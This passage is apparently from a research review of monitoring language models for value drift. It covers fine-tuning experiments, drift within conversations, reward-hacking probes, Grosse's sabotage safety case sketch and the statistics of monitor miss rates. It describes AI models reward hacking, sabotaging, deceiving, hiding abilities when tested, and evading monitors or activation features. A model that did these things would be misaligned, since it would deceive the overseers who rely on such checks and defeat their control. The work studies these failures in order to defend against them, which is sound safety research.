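In all of these tests, the models' answers showed which checkpoints had drifted. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (Kaplan, 2026) reports a case in which the internal readings were abnormal even though the answers looked normal. Kaplan fine-tuned two models on 6,000 medical questions and answers. Llama 3.1 8B answers directly, while Qwen3.5-9B can reason in writing before it answers, a feature an operator can switch off.

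Kaplan trained the models on medical answers and varied the share that were subtly harmful, which he calls the dose, from 0% to 100%. The rest were correct, and he kept the questions and the amount of training the same. He compared each model mainly with its 0% version.

He tested behaviour with 30 questions about self-interest, each in six wordings. In effect, these tested whether the model would turn down resources or access that its task didn't need. He also used 30 questions about whether it would accept being stopped or modified, and 35 harmful requests from a standard benchmark. A larger model, Llama 3.3 70B, classified the replies as aligned or not aligned.

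Kaplan calibrated this test by having every version of every model answer all the questions twice. The true difference between two samples from the same version is zero. On self-interest, the 95% interval for the measured difference excluded zero in 2 of 40 cases, which is the number expected by chance. The known doses served as reference values. From the remaining noise, he calculated the smallest change that the test would detect 80% of the time. It was about 3 percentage points for Qwen with reasoning on, and roughly 6.5 to 11 points for Qwen with reasoning off and for Llama. Very little of the noise came from the classifier, so adding questions would improve precision more than using a better classifier would.

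He took the internal readings with Nghiem and colleagues' published code. The table gives the results for Qwen. The self-interest rows show the change in aligned answers from the 0% model, in percentage points, and the power-seeking row shows how far the reading had moved, as a share of its full shift.

| Harmful share of training data | 25% | 50% | 75% | 90% | 100% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Self-interest, reasoning on | 0.0 | −0.9 | −1.2 | −8.7 | −12.1 |
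| Self-interest, reasoning off | −4.7 | −15.0 | −30.4 | −36.1 | −42.9 |
| Harmful medical advice, reasoning on | 0% | 0% | 2% | 4% | 7% |
| Harmful medical advice, reasoning off | 8% | 25% | 42% | 51% | 54% |
| Internal power-seeking reading | 20% | 49% | 71% | 94% | 100% |

With reasoning on, the model trained on 75% harmful advice would have passed. Kaplan estimates that this result could hide a change of at most about 3 points. With reasoning off, the same weights gave 30 points fewer aligned answers, and the internal reading had already moved most of the way to that of the fully harmful version.

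Very little reasoning was enough to hide the drift. In a separate experiment at the 75% dose, the gap in self-interest was 21 points with no reasoning and 5 points with a limit of 256 reasoning tokens, which usually cut the model off mid-thought. Replacing the reasoning with 256 tokens of repeated dots also seemed to hide some of the drift, though this result is less certain. The model does not appear to have been scheming. When Kaplan had the reasoning itself scored, under 2% of replies combined misaligned reasoning with an aligned answer. He suggests that the training, which contained no written reasoning, mostly changed how the model answers when it doesn't reason first, or that reasoning first lets its original safety training take effect again. He has not yet tested these explanations against each other.

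This result is the best evidence so far that a trait monitor can reveal something ordinary testing misses. But Kaplan took the internal readings on the prompt alone, with reasoning switched off, and they match the model's behaviour when it does not reason, as one should perhaps expect. For a system that always reasons before acting, the readings would have overstated the immediate danger, although the drift would still be present and could affect behaviour if someone later shortened the reasoning to save money.

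The readings were also poor at telling harmful training from harmless training. Training on correct medical advice moved Qwen's power-seeking reading about twice as far as the further shift caused by harmful content, but it did not make the model's answers on self-interest any less aligned. A developer who compared the trained model only with the original could have reported a large change in power-seeking after harmless training. Kaplan could subtract the harmless part of the shift because he had trained a matching model on correct answers. In an ordinary training run, nobody knows which data are harmful, so there is no obvious way to build the matching model. The seven-trait monitor did better in the sports experiment, probably because it combines several readings and its calibration included harmless runs.

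Readings also vary randomly between training runs. Two models trained on the same data with different seeds differed by up to about 20% of the full shift on some traits. For power-seeking in Qwen the difference was 16%, so a reading of 20% at the 25% harmful dose is barely distinguishable from random variation. The size of a reading is also an imprecise guide to how much behaviour has changed. At the 75% dose, Llama's power-seeking reading had reached 94% of its full shift, while the change in its self-interest answers had reached only about 61%.

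### Can a weak judge still detect a change?

Kaplan argues that a judge can be less capable than the model it assesses if the question is only whether the model has changed. If the judge makes the same mistakes before and after, they cancel out in the comparison. He says this does not hold for changes that fall entirely within the judge's blind spots, or for models that recognise tests. His own questions looked like tests, averaging 6 out of 7 when rated for this, but answers to the more test-like questions drifted no less than answers to the others.

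The argument is sound for a model that has not changed, where any consistent judge will find no difference on average. For a model that has changed, the errors do not simply cancel. Suppose the judge passes a share g of good answers and a share b of bad ones, and the proportion of bad answers rises by Δ. The pass rate then falls by

(g − b) × Δ

so a judge that can hardly tell good from bad will register hardly any of the change. The classifier that Kaplan used for medical advice did well here. In a check on known answers it passed every correct one and 23% of the harmful ones, and so would register 77% of a change. The imagined reviewer of very advanced work, who passes 95% of honest work and 90% of sabotaged work, would register 5%. A rise of 30 points in sabotage would lower the pass rate by 1.5 points, which is below what Kaplan's test can detect even under its best conditions.

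The errors must also stay the same, which is doubtful when the later model is more capable. If it has become better at making bad work look good, b rises between the two measurements, and the pass rate could go up even while the work gets worse. Kaplan's argument is strongest for questions like his own, where the model states what it would do and a judge of modest ability can understand the answer, and much weaker for work that people cannot grade.

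### Drift within a conversation

Activations along a trait direction can also move a long way when the weights don't change. Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026), in *The Assistant Axis*, studied how far a model is from the helpful assistant its developers trained it to be. They had three open models (Gemma 2 27B, Qwen 3 32B and Llama 3.3 70B) play 275 roles, such as editor, jester and ghost, and averaged the activations for each role over up to 1,200 responses. They then subtracted the average of the roles from the average for the models' ordinary responses, and called the resulting direction the Assistant Axis.

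The team then had other models play users in long conversations, with 100 conversations per subject and up to 15 turns in each. The models stayed close to the assistant end of the axis when helping with coding and writing, but moved steadily away from it in therapy-like conversations and in philosophical ones about the nature of AI. This happened in all three models, whichever of three other models played the user. In one case study, Llama drifted away from the assistant role over a conversation with a simulated user in distress and ended up encouraging suicidal thoughts.

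The models mostly followed the user. The user's latest message accounted for 53% to 77% of the variation in a model's position on the axis, but only about 10% of the variation in how far it had just moved. Practical questions could return a model to its normal range. After agreeing to play a broker who deals in inside information, Qwen consistently gave unethical help until a series of how-to questions brought it back. It then refused the next harmful request about half the time. *White-Box Monitoring for Personality Mirroring in Conversational AI* describes a similar dependence in 2,940 simulated conversations with Gemma 2 27B. The model took on the user's style without being told to, and with neutral users the topic explained 53% to 64% of the variation in its trait readings.

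Lu and colleagues found that distance from the assistant role, measured along an axis in the model's activations, predicts harm only moderately. They put a model into a role and then made a harmful request. The correlation between the model's starting position on the axis and its rate of harmful answers had a magnitude of 0.39 to 0.52. The angel and demon roles are about equally far from the assistant, but the demon complies with harmful requests more often. Position on the axis still has some causal influence. When the team kept the activations from falling below a typical value on the axis, harmful answers to role-play attacks dropped by nearly 60%, with no loss on tests of ability.

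The checkpoint is the same throughout, so none of this is value drift as defined here, but it does make value drift harder to measure. If a developer took readings from live conversations, a shift in what users talk about could look like a shift in the model. Fixed prompts avoid that problem, but two checkpoints could match on every prompt that Nghiem and colleagues use while one of them abandons the assistant role much sooner in a long conversation. No experiment here compares how soon different checkpoints abandon the role.

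### Monitors of single acts

A related kind of monitor looks for a single act of misbehaviour and does not need a reference checkpoint. Goodfire, a company that researches the internals of AI models, studied reward hacking in *Models know when they’re reward hacking* (2026). A model reward hacks when it gets a high score on a task without really doing it, for example by copying a solution or exploiting a flaw in the grading. Goodfire found reward hacking in 50% to 96% of attempts by three of the most capable open models (Kimi K3, GLM 5.2 and Qwen 3.8 Max) on three common benchmarks.

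The company found a direction that accompanies this behaviour by subtracting average activations between sets of simple, artificial code examples, much as a trait monitor does with opposed prompts. Researchers checked what the direction meant by finding the internet texts that activated it most. One was about manufacturers who design computers to be fast only during speed tests. Goodfire's probes for reward hacking caught cases that a model reading the chain of thought had missed, and they generalised well beyond their training data.

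These models are far larger than those in the fine-tuning experiments, so the result is some evidence that such directions exist in more capable systems. However, a single act is easier to verify than a trait, because someone who finds the copied solution can confirm the alarm. The LessWrong post *linear probes add little for verifiable reward hacking* argues that in such cases the probe adds little to the check.

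A model that cheats does not necessarily have bad values in general. *Reward Hacking Without Egregious Misalignment in an RL-Only Setting* describes training Kimi K2.5 and GPT-OSS 120b to cheat, using a wide range of coding tasks that invite it. Both learned to cheat reliably, and the habit carried over to similar situations such as a chess test. But they sometimes ignored shortcuts that seemed obvious to the researchers, and often did not try very hard. A developer could run a probe for cheating on the same tasks at two checkpoints and compare how often it fires. This would measure drift in that habit, but would not show whether anything else had changed.

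### How the researchers knew

The drift experiments used models of between 7 and 70 billion parameters, well short of the most capable systems. In the fine-tuning studies, the researchers knew what to expect because they had put the harm into the training data themselves. The conversational drift was more spontaneous, though the users were simulated and Lu and colleagues chose the topics.

Every study that links readings to harm also relies on a judge that can recognise that harm. The judges in these studies were fairly reliable. Gemini 2.5 Flash regraded the final answers from the 36 main test runs of Nghiem and colleagues and agreed with GPT-4o every time about which were dangerous. Lu and colleagues' judge agreed with a human on 91.6% of 200 answers. No such judge exists for the work that matters when a model is hard to evaluate.

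The Qwen model trained on 75% harmful advice comes closest to that situation, because its internal readings had shifted but its normal answers did not reveal the shift. Even there, Kaplan could find out what the shift meant by switching off the model's reasoning and grading its answers. If people had been unable to grade the answers with reasoning on or off, they could not have told whether the harmful advice or the sound advice had caused the shift.

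## How would a safety case use internal monitoring?

The most detailed published plan for basing a safety case on a model's internals is a hypothetical one that Roger Grosse wrote in 2024. It is one of his *Three Sketches of ASL-4 Safety Case Components*, which Anthropic published on its research blog. ASL-4, or AI Safety Level 4, was then a future level on the company's scale of dangerous capabilities. Grosse imagines a developer that can't rule out that its model could cause a catastrophe or cheat on safety tests. The experiments in the sketch are imaginary and all turn out well, but Grosse still says that none of his sketches fully deals with the danger.

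The danger is sabotage, which could take several forms. A model might plant weaknesses in an organisation's software over many sessions, or hide its abilities and motives until after its release. If the developer uses it to check other models, it might also let an unsafe one through. The imaginary developer claims that the model can't sabotage the organisation or its oversight without setting off a monitor of its internal features, and that it can't behave differently in tests and in real use without getting caught.

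Neither claim requires the model to have good values. In the same document, Grosse writes that it would be better to show directly that a model is not malign, but that he knows of no promising way to do this in general. The no-drift argument is an attempt to do part of this, by showing that a model is no worse than one people have already accepted.

### Features that should almost never be active

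The developer trains sparse autoencoders on every layer of the model. Staff list human concepts connected with sabotage, such as deception, secret agendas and malign plans, and look for matching features. A weaker model, which has failed every test of its ability to commit sabotage, labels the features. Staff also record which features activate when they instruct or steer the monitored model to be misaligned.

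People then sort the matches by hand. Features of moderate concern, such as deception, can activate for innocent reasons, but frequent activation may indicate a bad tendency. A feature of high concern, such as the intent to carry out a harmful plan, should activate so rarely in innocent use that a single case justifies ending the session. Researchers then study what happened, if the user's agreement allows it. After more than a handful of such cases, the developer withdraws the model and goes back to a weaker one.

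The developer gives the model the same test with two introductions to check whether it behaves differently when it treats the conversation as real. One introduction describes a real, unmonitored conversation, and the other describes a test before release. Researchers steer features related to truth so that the model treats each introduction as true. If the model were hiding an ability, it should score higher with the first introduction. In the hypothetical results, it doesn't score higher, and it never takes the opportunities to misbehave that the researchers planted.

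The developer never uses the monitored features in training. If it penalised the model whenever the deception feature became active, the model could avoid the penalty either by deceiving less or by deceiving without activating the feature, and the monitor would give the same reading in both cases. Keeping the features out of training preserves them as an independent check, but gives up a possibly good way to make the model more honest. Grosse acknowledges that a weaker rule may be enough.

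### Four validation steps

Step V1.1 tests the features on three model organisms that represent the most plausible forms of malign AI. Some features of concern must be active every time one of these models misbehaves, and inactive in harmless situations. Switching the features off must also prevent the misbehaviour, which suggests that they help cause it. One version of this step saves effort by reusing features learned before the model's later training, but it works only if they keep their meaning through that training. A trait monitor with fixed directions has the same limitation. The safer version repeats the whole search for each organism, without using any information about how researchers trained it.

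Step V1.2 addresses features that the autoencoder never learned. The developer measures how many training examples it takes to implant a backdoor, and how often a concept must occur before the autoencoder learns a feature for it. Suppose a backdoor takes 1,000 examples and a feature takes 10 occurrences (both numbers are invented). The autoencoder would then have to process at least 1% of the model's original training data to cover 10 of the backdoor examples on average. Grosse reasons that a deliberately designed backdoor needs fewer examples than misalignment that arises naturally, so an autoencoder that would find the backdoor should also find the natural misalignment. He doubts that the real numbers would make this practical.

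In step V1.3, researchers check the truth features used in the two-introduction test. They look at when these features are active and whether steering them changes the model's behaviour the way a change of belief would.

In step V1.4, a red team builds a model that misbehaves in some specific context, and a blue team runs the whole procedure on it. The red team knows the procedure but not the particular features, and must explain how such a fault could arise in real training. In the sketch, the blue team catches every bad model. Grosse admits that the whole case ultimately depends on this contest and that he doesn't know what result should count as passing. If the red team wins once, and the blue team then improves its procedure and wins every later round, the improved procedure may work only on the models that the red team happened to build.

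### Objections to the sketch

A feature for harmful intent will probably be active when the model writes about Voldemort, and it may be hard to tell whether the model is writing about a villain or planning harm itself. Nicholas Goldowsky-Dill, then at Apollo Research, asked how anyone would find features of high concern. An autoencoder learns features from examples in which they are active, but these features should almost never be active in normal use. Researchers could prompt the model to behave badly, but a developer should not want a model that takes catastrophic actions when told to. They could also use transcripts of harmful behaviour from elsewhere, or an earlier version of the model. All of these depend on the feature working the same way when the deployed model misbehaves without being prompted.

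Grosse agreed that this was an open problem. He suggested that the alarm sound if the feature for harmful intent is active and features that attribute the thought to a fictional character are not. The novelist would then not set off the alarm, but the rule would also miss a model that does real harm while playing a part.

In the LessWrong discussion *Anthropic three sketches of ASL 4 safety case components*, one commenter questioned whether a feature that causes sabotage in one model is necessary for sabotage in others. If switching off a feature stops sabotage in a model organism, the feature contributes to sabotage there. But other features might produce sabotage in another model, and a more intelligent model would presumably have more ways to do it. Another commenter replied that they would be more than about 80% confident of catching any given attempt if the feature were necessary in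 every case across a diverse and realistic set of model organisms, and if researchers found it with very little tuning on those cases. This second commenter thought it unlikely that any feature would meet both conditions.

Three model organisms are also very few, since a method that fails on 63% of such models would still pass three in a row about 5% of the time. A third commenter guessed that success on all three would still leave a one-in-three chance that the monitor fails completely in real use. The same commenter pointed out that the case assumes, without saying so, that people who analyse a flagged session will recognise serious misbehaviour. This assumption may well be the weakest part of the case for a hard-to-evaluate model, because the analysts may be unable to tell sabotage from a false alarm.

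Grosse worried that a model's internal representations might shift during a very long session, so that the learned features stop detecting what they should. He also assumed that a model couldn't alter its own activations to evade features it had never encountered in training, but conceded that a real safety case would have to justify this assumption. As a test, a commenter in the same discussion proposed finding Claude's representation of the Golden Gate Bridge, asking the model for a San Francisco travel guide that activates this representation as little as possible, and seeing whether larger models do this better. Newer models are far better than older ones at controlling their written reasoning on request, so the equivalent test for activations seems well worth running.

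In *Towards evaluations-based safety cases for AI scheming*, Balesni, Hobbhahn and colleagues (2024) also judged that arguments from a model's alignment were too immature to be the core of a safety case. They would use such arguments only as added support, and they noted that the interpretability methods involved were mostly not yet validated. Anthropic's first real report on sabotage risk, written in 2025, used no interpretability methods, according to *Summary and comments on Anthropic's pilot sabotage risk*.

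### From rare thoughts to slow drift

Grosse's monitor checks each session separately for a thought that should almost never occur, but value drift may never produce a session that looks alarming. Suppose a deception feature was active in 2% of sessions at the reference checkpoint and is active in 3% now. Each of those sessions might have an innocent explanation, and only the increase in the rate would show that something had changed. To have an 80% chance of detecting that increase, a developer would need about 3,800 sessions from each checkpoint.

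Features of moderate concern are therefore a better starting point for monitoring drift than features of high concern. The sketch already treats frequent activity in the moderate-concern features as a warning, but it gives no baseline and doesn't put a number on "frequent". A safety case about drift needs a reference checkpoint, a limit on change from that checkpoint, and a rule for what the developer does when the change exceeds the limit.

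Most of this structure exists in general form. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (Lee, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) offers reusable patterns of argument, including one for the claim that "AI system X remains acceptably safe after update U". The evidence for that claim is a controlled procedure for making and reversing updates, a comparison with the previous version, running indicators that stay within limits declared in advance, and a record of who approved the change. Another pattern, for tasks with no known right answers, compares the system with one that people already accept and requires that the increase in risk, Δ, is no larger than a margin, δ, at a stated level of confidence.

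The update pattern requires "no statistically significant degradation", which is too weak for drift because a small enough test will rarely find anything significant. A developer who tests too little would fail if the upper 95% confidence limit on the rise in misaligned answers had to be within a set margin. Suppose the margin is 2 percentage points and a test measures a rise of 0.5 with a standard error of 1. The rise is not significant, but its upper limit is 0.5 + 1.645 × 1, or about 2.1 points, so the test has not shown that the true rise is within the margin. Four times as many questions would halve the standard error, and the same measured rise would then have an upper limit of about 1.3 points, which passes.

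Even the margin test is easy to misapply. Lee and colleagues tried their pattern on a system in which an AI model replaces one of two people who score bids for government contracts. In 200 artificial cases, the person and the AI were inconsistent 2.8% of the time, compared with 3.0% for two people. The team compared the full 2.8%, rather than the change of −0.2 points, with its margin of 5%. By that test, the system would have passed even if inconsistency had risen from 3.0% to 4.9%. Consistency is also weak evidence that the scores were right, since two reviewers can share a mistake.

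### The claims in a drift case

The sketch becomes a tree of claims when rewritten for value drift. R is the reference checkpoint and M is the model the developer wants to use.

Top claim: for the stated use, M's values differ from R's by no more than a tolerated amount, and R's values were acceptable.

1. R is a sound reference.
   - People could judge R's work, and found its values acceptable for a model with M's abilities and M's use.
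   - R's good behaviour did not depend on its recognising a test.
2. The readings respond to the drift that matters.
   - The trait directions mean the same thing in M as in R.
   - On models with known drift of the relevant kinds, the monitor's miss rate is below a stated figure.
   - Nobody trained M on the readings, or used them to choose between training runs.
3. The change is within the margin.
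   - The developer set the margin before the training began, and set it in terms of behaviour.
   - The upper confidence limit on the change since R, and not just since the previous checkpoint, is below the margin.
4. The developer acts when the change exceeds the margin.
   - A small excess leads to an investigation, and a large one to a return to the last accepted checkpoint.
   - If the investigation can't explain the change, the developer treats it as drift.
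5. Other evidence covers harms that an average can hide.

Grosse's test with two introductions would support the claim that R's good behaviour was genuine, and it would be easier to run on R than on M because people can still judge what R does. The evidence for the second claim is much thinner. Nghiem and colleagues measured a miss rate of 1.8%, which would support that claim, but the figure holds for small models whose training resembled the calibration runs.

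The margin must refer to behaviour because the size of a raw reading means little by itself. In one of Kaplan's models, harmless training moved the power-seeking reading about twice as far as harmful content then moved it. If the harmful content's effect is one unit, the harmless model ended up about two units from the start and the harmful one about three. Only a margin between two and three units would separate them, and to choose it a developer would already have to know how far harmless training moves the reading.

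The response to an alarm has two stages because some alarms will be false. A monitor that wrongly flags 2% of harmless checkpoints would raise about ten false alarms in a training run with 500 of them, and no developer will discard its work that often. *Recursive Governance* (2026), a framework for detecting drift in AI agents, sets the threshold according to how many false alarms an organisation can tolerate. An agent that exceeds the threshold by up to 50% keeps working while it is reviewed, and one that exceeds it by more is taken out of service. The rule separated drifted agents from sound ones perfectly in a simulation, but the calibration matched the test conditions, which may not be the case in real training.

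A review has to end in a decision, which is harder to reach for drift than for Grosse's single sessions because there is no suspicious transcript to read when an average has moved. Investigators can test the checkpoint on simpler work that people can grade, look for the training data responsible, or train a comparison model on data they trust. If none of this explains the change, the tree makes drift the default explanation, because a developer under commercial pressure will be tempted to call the change harmless.

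Sometimes a developer changes a model's values on purpose, for example to make it refuse fewer harmless requests. *The Ineliminable Anchor* (2026) treats an authorised change of goal as a new reference for measuring later drift. This is sensible, but a developer could abuse it by approving each unwelcome change after the fact, which would reset the measured drift to zero. A new reference should get the same examination as the old one, which is hard to provide once people can no longer judge the model's work.

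*The Ineliminable Anchor* also proves a limit on what any such case can claim. Suppose two runs of a system can leave identical records even though only one has drifted, because what the goal refers to lies partly outside the record. For example, an assistant devoted to "the administrator" might have the same activations whether the administrator is legitimate or an intruder. A monitor that uses only the record must classify both runs the same way, so it is wrong about one of them and cannot certify the complete absence of drift. Useful statistical guarantees are still possible for narrower kinds of drift with labelled examples, so a developer should name the kinds its case covers.

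The fifth claim is necessary because a model with a bad disposition may act on it very rarely. Balesni and colleagues describe a model that takes only one in 10,000 good opportunities to misbehave. It would probably pass any practical set of tests but could still misbehave in deployment, which lasts much longer. The average reading might not change either. A monitor for single acts, like the one in the 2024 sketch, would have to cover this case.

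A different approach is to keep correcting the model during deployment. AISI's *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (2025) covers a training method in which AI systems argue against each other before a judge. One of its main claims is that the model's error rate will stay the same throughout deployment, which is close to claiming that the model won't drift. Continued training on feedback is supposed to keep the rate steady. This works only in low-stakes settings, where serious harm takes many bad actions, because otherwise the correction may come too late. A trait monitor doesn't correct the model, but developers can use it to block a model before deployment.

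### When written reasoning shows nothing

Proposals to monitor a model's chain of thought rely on the same inference from silence. Schulz (2025), in *A Concrete Roadmap towards Safety Cases based on Chain-of-Thought Monitoring*, points out that they treat the absence of certain thoughts in the text as strong evidence that the model doesn't have them. He rejects this as a general assumption, because a model can base an answer on something it never mentions, or write a justification after reaching the answer. His roadmap relies on silence in a more limited way. The developer shows first that the model can't carry out the dangerous act without written reasoning, and then that a monitor would catch the reasoning if the model wrote it.

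This gives the case a reason why the signal has to appear, which Grosse's sketch lacks. All of a model's thinking passes through its activations, but nothing guarantees that a harmful thought will activate the features on a developer's list. The drift case has the same gap, and Schulz's argument can't fill it because values can drift without long reasoning.

His argument is also harder to make than it was in 2025. He supposed that a model probably couldn't, for example, escape from a server without working through the steps in writing. GPT-6 Astra's results in maths without written reasoning make that assumption less safe. Such abilities are also difficult to measure. A model can work through a problem in its answer, which makes it look more capable without written reasoning than it is. But it may also need meaningless filler text to do its best, so a test that allows no text at all can underestimate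 it.

Schulz warns that developers can select for models that evade a monitor even if they never train against it, and this applies directly to trait monitors. Suppose two training methods each produce drift in 10% of runs, but the monitor can detect only the first method's drift. A developer who keeps the method with fewer alarms will choose the second, which is just as likely to produce a bad model but whose drift goes undetected. Grosse's rule against training on the features does not prevent this, so the tree also has a rule against choosing between runs by their monitor readings. In practice, a developer is unlikely to ignore an alarm when deciding what to train next, but it could at least keep some readings sealed until the final assessment.

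### The view from safety engineering

Feakins and colleagues object, more basically, that AI researchers have adopted the term "safety case" but left out much of the practice. Engineering decisions throughout an aircraft's development make it safe to fly, and test flights are only one part of the argument for its safety. AI researchers tend to start with a finished model and argue that it is safe because testers found nothing wrong.

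In established practice, engineers identify the hazards and estimate how likely and severe each one is. They remove the hazards they can and reduce the others. A named person then decides whether to accept the remaining risk. In the UK, the standard is that risk must be "as low as reasonably practicable", so further measures are necessary unless their cost is grossly disproportionate to the benefit. Without this work, a safety case can become what engineers call "paper safety", a document that approves a decision somebody has already made.

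To show the alternative, Feakins and colleagues sketch a safety case whose top-level goal is that an AI system does not lead to catastrophic impact. Under this goal they place two hazardous events: deceptive alignment, in which a model only pretends to share its developers' aims, and the ability to help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. For each event they list controls during development, at deployment and afterwards.

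By this standard, the drift tree needs a sixth claim, that the training between R and M gave the model no incentive to drift. The existing five cover what the developer measures after training, but give no reason to expect that the training left the model's values unchanged.

Another of Grosse's three sketches suggests how to gather evidence for this. Researchers give a model a private space for reasoning that the training process doesn't score, and adjust the model until it deceives in 10% to 90% of cases. They then check whether deceptive answers earn higher rewards than honest ones, and whether deception becomes more common as training proceeds. If neither happens, the training probably doesn't encourage deception. The method assumes that training which rewards hidden deception would also reward deception that the model writes down. Grosse proposed it only for ordinary training in helpfulness,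 harmlessness and honesty. Today's most capable models also learn from long tasks with measurable results, and the incentives in that training are harder to analyse.

The comparison with aircraft is limited because nobody can yet calculate what values a training run will produce, the way engineers can calculate how a wing will respond to a load. Lee and colleagues stress that developers discover much of what a model is like only after training it, so a safety case for a model must rely more on tests and monitors than one for an aircraft does. Feakins and colleagues accept that many of their field's quantitative methods may not transfer.

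Experience gives some support to their objection to dividing a safety case into separate components. Bowman (2025), in *Lessons Learned from the First Misalignment Safety Case*, reports that the usual division into capability, alignment and control proved inadequate when Anthropic analysed a real model. Claims about drift can't be assessed separately either, because how much drift a developer can tolerate depends on what the model can do and what else would stop it. Whoever accepts the remaining risk has to consider both when setting the margin.

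## When does a monitor's silence count as evidence?

Most of the readings in a drift case would be quiet, and a quiet reading is worth only as much as the monitor's error rates allow. Let m be the miss rate, the share of drifted models that the monitor passes, and f the false-alarm rate, the share of undrifted models that it flags. A drifted model gives a quiet reading with probability m, and an undrifted one with probability 1 − f. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in the light of evidence, then gives

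odds of drift after a quiet reading = odds before × m / (1 − f)

Suppose that 100 of every 1,000 models have drifted, so the prior probability of drift is 10%. Nghiem and colleagues measured a miss rate of 1.8% and a false-alarm rate of 2.0% in their main test. A monitor with those rates would pass about 2 of the 100 drifted models and 882 of the 900 undrifted ones, so a model that passes has about a 0.2% chance of having drifted.

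The result is much worse if the monitor can't detect some kinds of drift, for instance because they don't move the activations along any direction it tracks. Suppose that 30 of the 100 drifted models have drifted in this way. The monitor passes them at the same rate as undrifted models, 98%, so it passes about 29 of them, along with about 1 of the other 70. The overall miss rate is then about 31%, and a model that passes has about a 3.4% chance of having drifted.

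Catching every one of the other 70 models would lower the probability only from 3.4% to 3.2%. Reducing the invisible share from 30% to 10% would lower it to 1.3%, even if the monitor got no better at detecting visible drift. A developer who has reached a miss rate of 2% on known kinds of drift should therefore spend the next year looking for unknown kinds.

The 10% and the 30% are illustrative. Nobody has measured how often large training runs produce drift, or how much of it a trait monitor would miss. The prior has to come from evidence other than the monitor, such as an analysis of what the training rewards. With the same monitor and the same 30%, a sceptic who starts with a 50% prior would still put the probability of drift at 24% after a quiet reading.

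The 1.8% and 2.0% are also rates per checkpoint, but the formula requires rates per model that a developer might deploy. The alarm went off at some point in all 24 training runs that became dangerous and in none of the 12 that stayed harmless. All five false alarms came in runs that later crossed the danger threshold. The per-run rates look better, but they come from only 36 runs.

Setting a probe's alarm threshold on the wrong unit can change its measured detection rate considerably. Cooney and colleagues tried to reproduce a 2025 deception probe that reportedly caught at least 96% of deceptive responses with 1% false alarms. The released code appeared to set the threshold using single-token scores, although the probe was supposed to judge the average score of a whole response. With the threshold set on whole responses, the probe caught 73.2%. If the prior probability of deception is 10%,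 this raises the probability of deception when the probe raises no alarm from 0.4% to 2.9%.

### How many drifted models does a test need?

To estimate the miss rate, a developer needs models that are known to have drifted. If the true miss rate is m, the chance that the monitor catches all of n such models is

(1 − m)ⁿ

A monitor with a 9.5% miss rate has a 5% chance of catching all of 30 model organisms. A developer who builds 30 and catches every one can therefore conclude, with 95% confidence, only that the miss rate is below about 10%. This limit is approximately 3 divided by the number of models. Showing that the miss rate is below 1.8% would take 165 model organisms without a miss, and showing that it is below 1% would take about 300.

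By the same calculation, catching all 24 dangerous runs limits the miss rate to about 12%. That limit is probably too low, because the 24 runs consist of eight combinations of model and dataset, each trained three times. If repeated runs of the same combination always gave the same result, the effective sample would be eight, and the limit would be about 31%.

These limits apply only to drift like that in the test. The calculation treats the model organisms as a random sample of the drift that might occur, but they include only drift that researchers know how to produce. In late 2025, for example, Anthropic tested lie detection in five settings with dishonest Claude models, some commercially deployed and others specially trained to lie. In one setting, a model follows an encoded instruction and denies doing so. Testing five settings covers more variety than testing one, but it doesn't show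 how often a monitor would miss lies in another setting. Narrow fine-tuning can also leave traces of its subject throughout a model's activations, which may make a model organism easier to catch than a model that drifted gradually in ordinary training.

A developer can estimate the share of kinds of drift that are invisible to a monitor by testing it on kinds left out of its calibration. Nghiem and colleagues tested their monitor this way on harmful advice. The sample size for this estimate is the number of kinds, not the number of models. Suppose the 30 model organisms represent six kinds of drift, and the monitor catches each kind when calibrated only on the other five. Even with no misses in six, up to 39% of kinds could be invisible to it, at 95% confidence. That limit assumes the next kind of drift comes from the same pool as the first six, which is hard to defend for a model more capable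 than any tested.

### False alarms and the threshold

A null test, which runs the monitor on models that have not drifted, is necessary but proves little by itself, because a monitor that was switched off would also pass. The test has to be paired with known positives, and the undrifted models should have had harmless training of the same type and length as the run being monitored. Kaplan's comparison of two samples from one unchanged model measures only sampling noise, so it would not reveal that harmless medical training can raise a power-seeking reading.

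False alarms have little effect on how strongly a monitor's silence counts as evidence. With the miss rate at 1.8%, raising the false-alarm rate from 2% to 20% increases the probability of drift after a quiet reading only from 0.20% to 0.25%. If the lower threshold that causes these extra false alarms also reduces the miss rate to 1%, that probability falls to about 0.14%. A monitor used to support a claim of no drift should therefore be more sensitive than one used as evidence that a model has drifted. The greater sensitivity leads to more investigations, and a developer who tires of them may raise the threshold again.

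In *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes*, McKenzie, Pawar and colleagues (2025) trained probes to recognise conversations in which a model's answer could lead to serious harm, then tested them on data quite unlike the synthetic conversations used for training. The best probe caught 43% of the high-stakes conversations at a false-alarm rate of 1%. If 10% of conversations were high-stakes, one that this probe did not flag would still have a 6% chance of being high-stakes. The probes caught far more at false-alarm rates of 20% to 40%, and McKenzie and colleagues suggest using them as a first filter before a more expensive check.

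Their test also contained only clear cases. GPT-4o rated the stakes from 1 to 10, and the team discarded everything between 4 and 7, along with cases where GPT-4o was unsure. This is a sensible way to get reliable labels, but it leaves out the cases that are hardest to detect. A trait monitor tested only on flagrantly misaligned models and healthy ones would have the same gap, so the test would not show whether the monitor can detect a model that is slowly drifting from healthy to misaligned.

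### Testing by people who don't know the answer

If the people who build a monitor also know which models have drifted, they will tend to adjust it until it works on those models. A blind auditing game, like the contest in step V1.4 of Grosse's sketch, prevents this, at least in the first round. The formula should therefore use the miss rate from that round.

Cooney and colleagues examine how results from such a game could support a claim like "there is less than a 5% probability that this model believes it has a goal to escape". One gap in the argument is that the game may be easier than reality. A red team has much less computing power and data than a company training its most advanced model, so it may never produce drift as well hidden as large-scale training could produce. Letting the red team train models directly against the detector would partly compensate, though nobody knows by how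 much.

A capable model might also recognise that it is being evaluated. It could then lie in easily detectable ways and save its subtler methods for deployment, which would make the measured miss rate too low. Cooney and colleagues are somewhat hopeful about this problem because it is easy to check whether a model has evaded a detector, so a red team can train the model to try its hardest by rewarding evasion. Nobody appears to have tested this approach for lie detection.

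A quiet reading counts as evidence only if the developer has not trained the deployed model on the monitor's readings or used them to choose between training runs. Otherwise, all the remaining drift may be invisible to the monitor, in which case a quiet reading leaves the probability of drift at 10%, however well the monitor did in the auditing game. Ordinary training can also make a test of the monitor out of date. *Do Activation Monitors Survive Model Updates?* (2026) concludes that developers should by default revalidate a monitor whenever the model's weights change, because some failures in its benchmark could be detected only by measuring again.

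### Does the behaviour need the direction?

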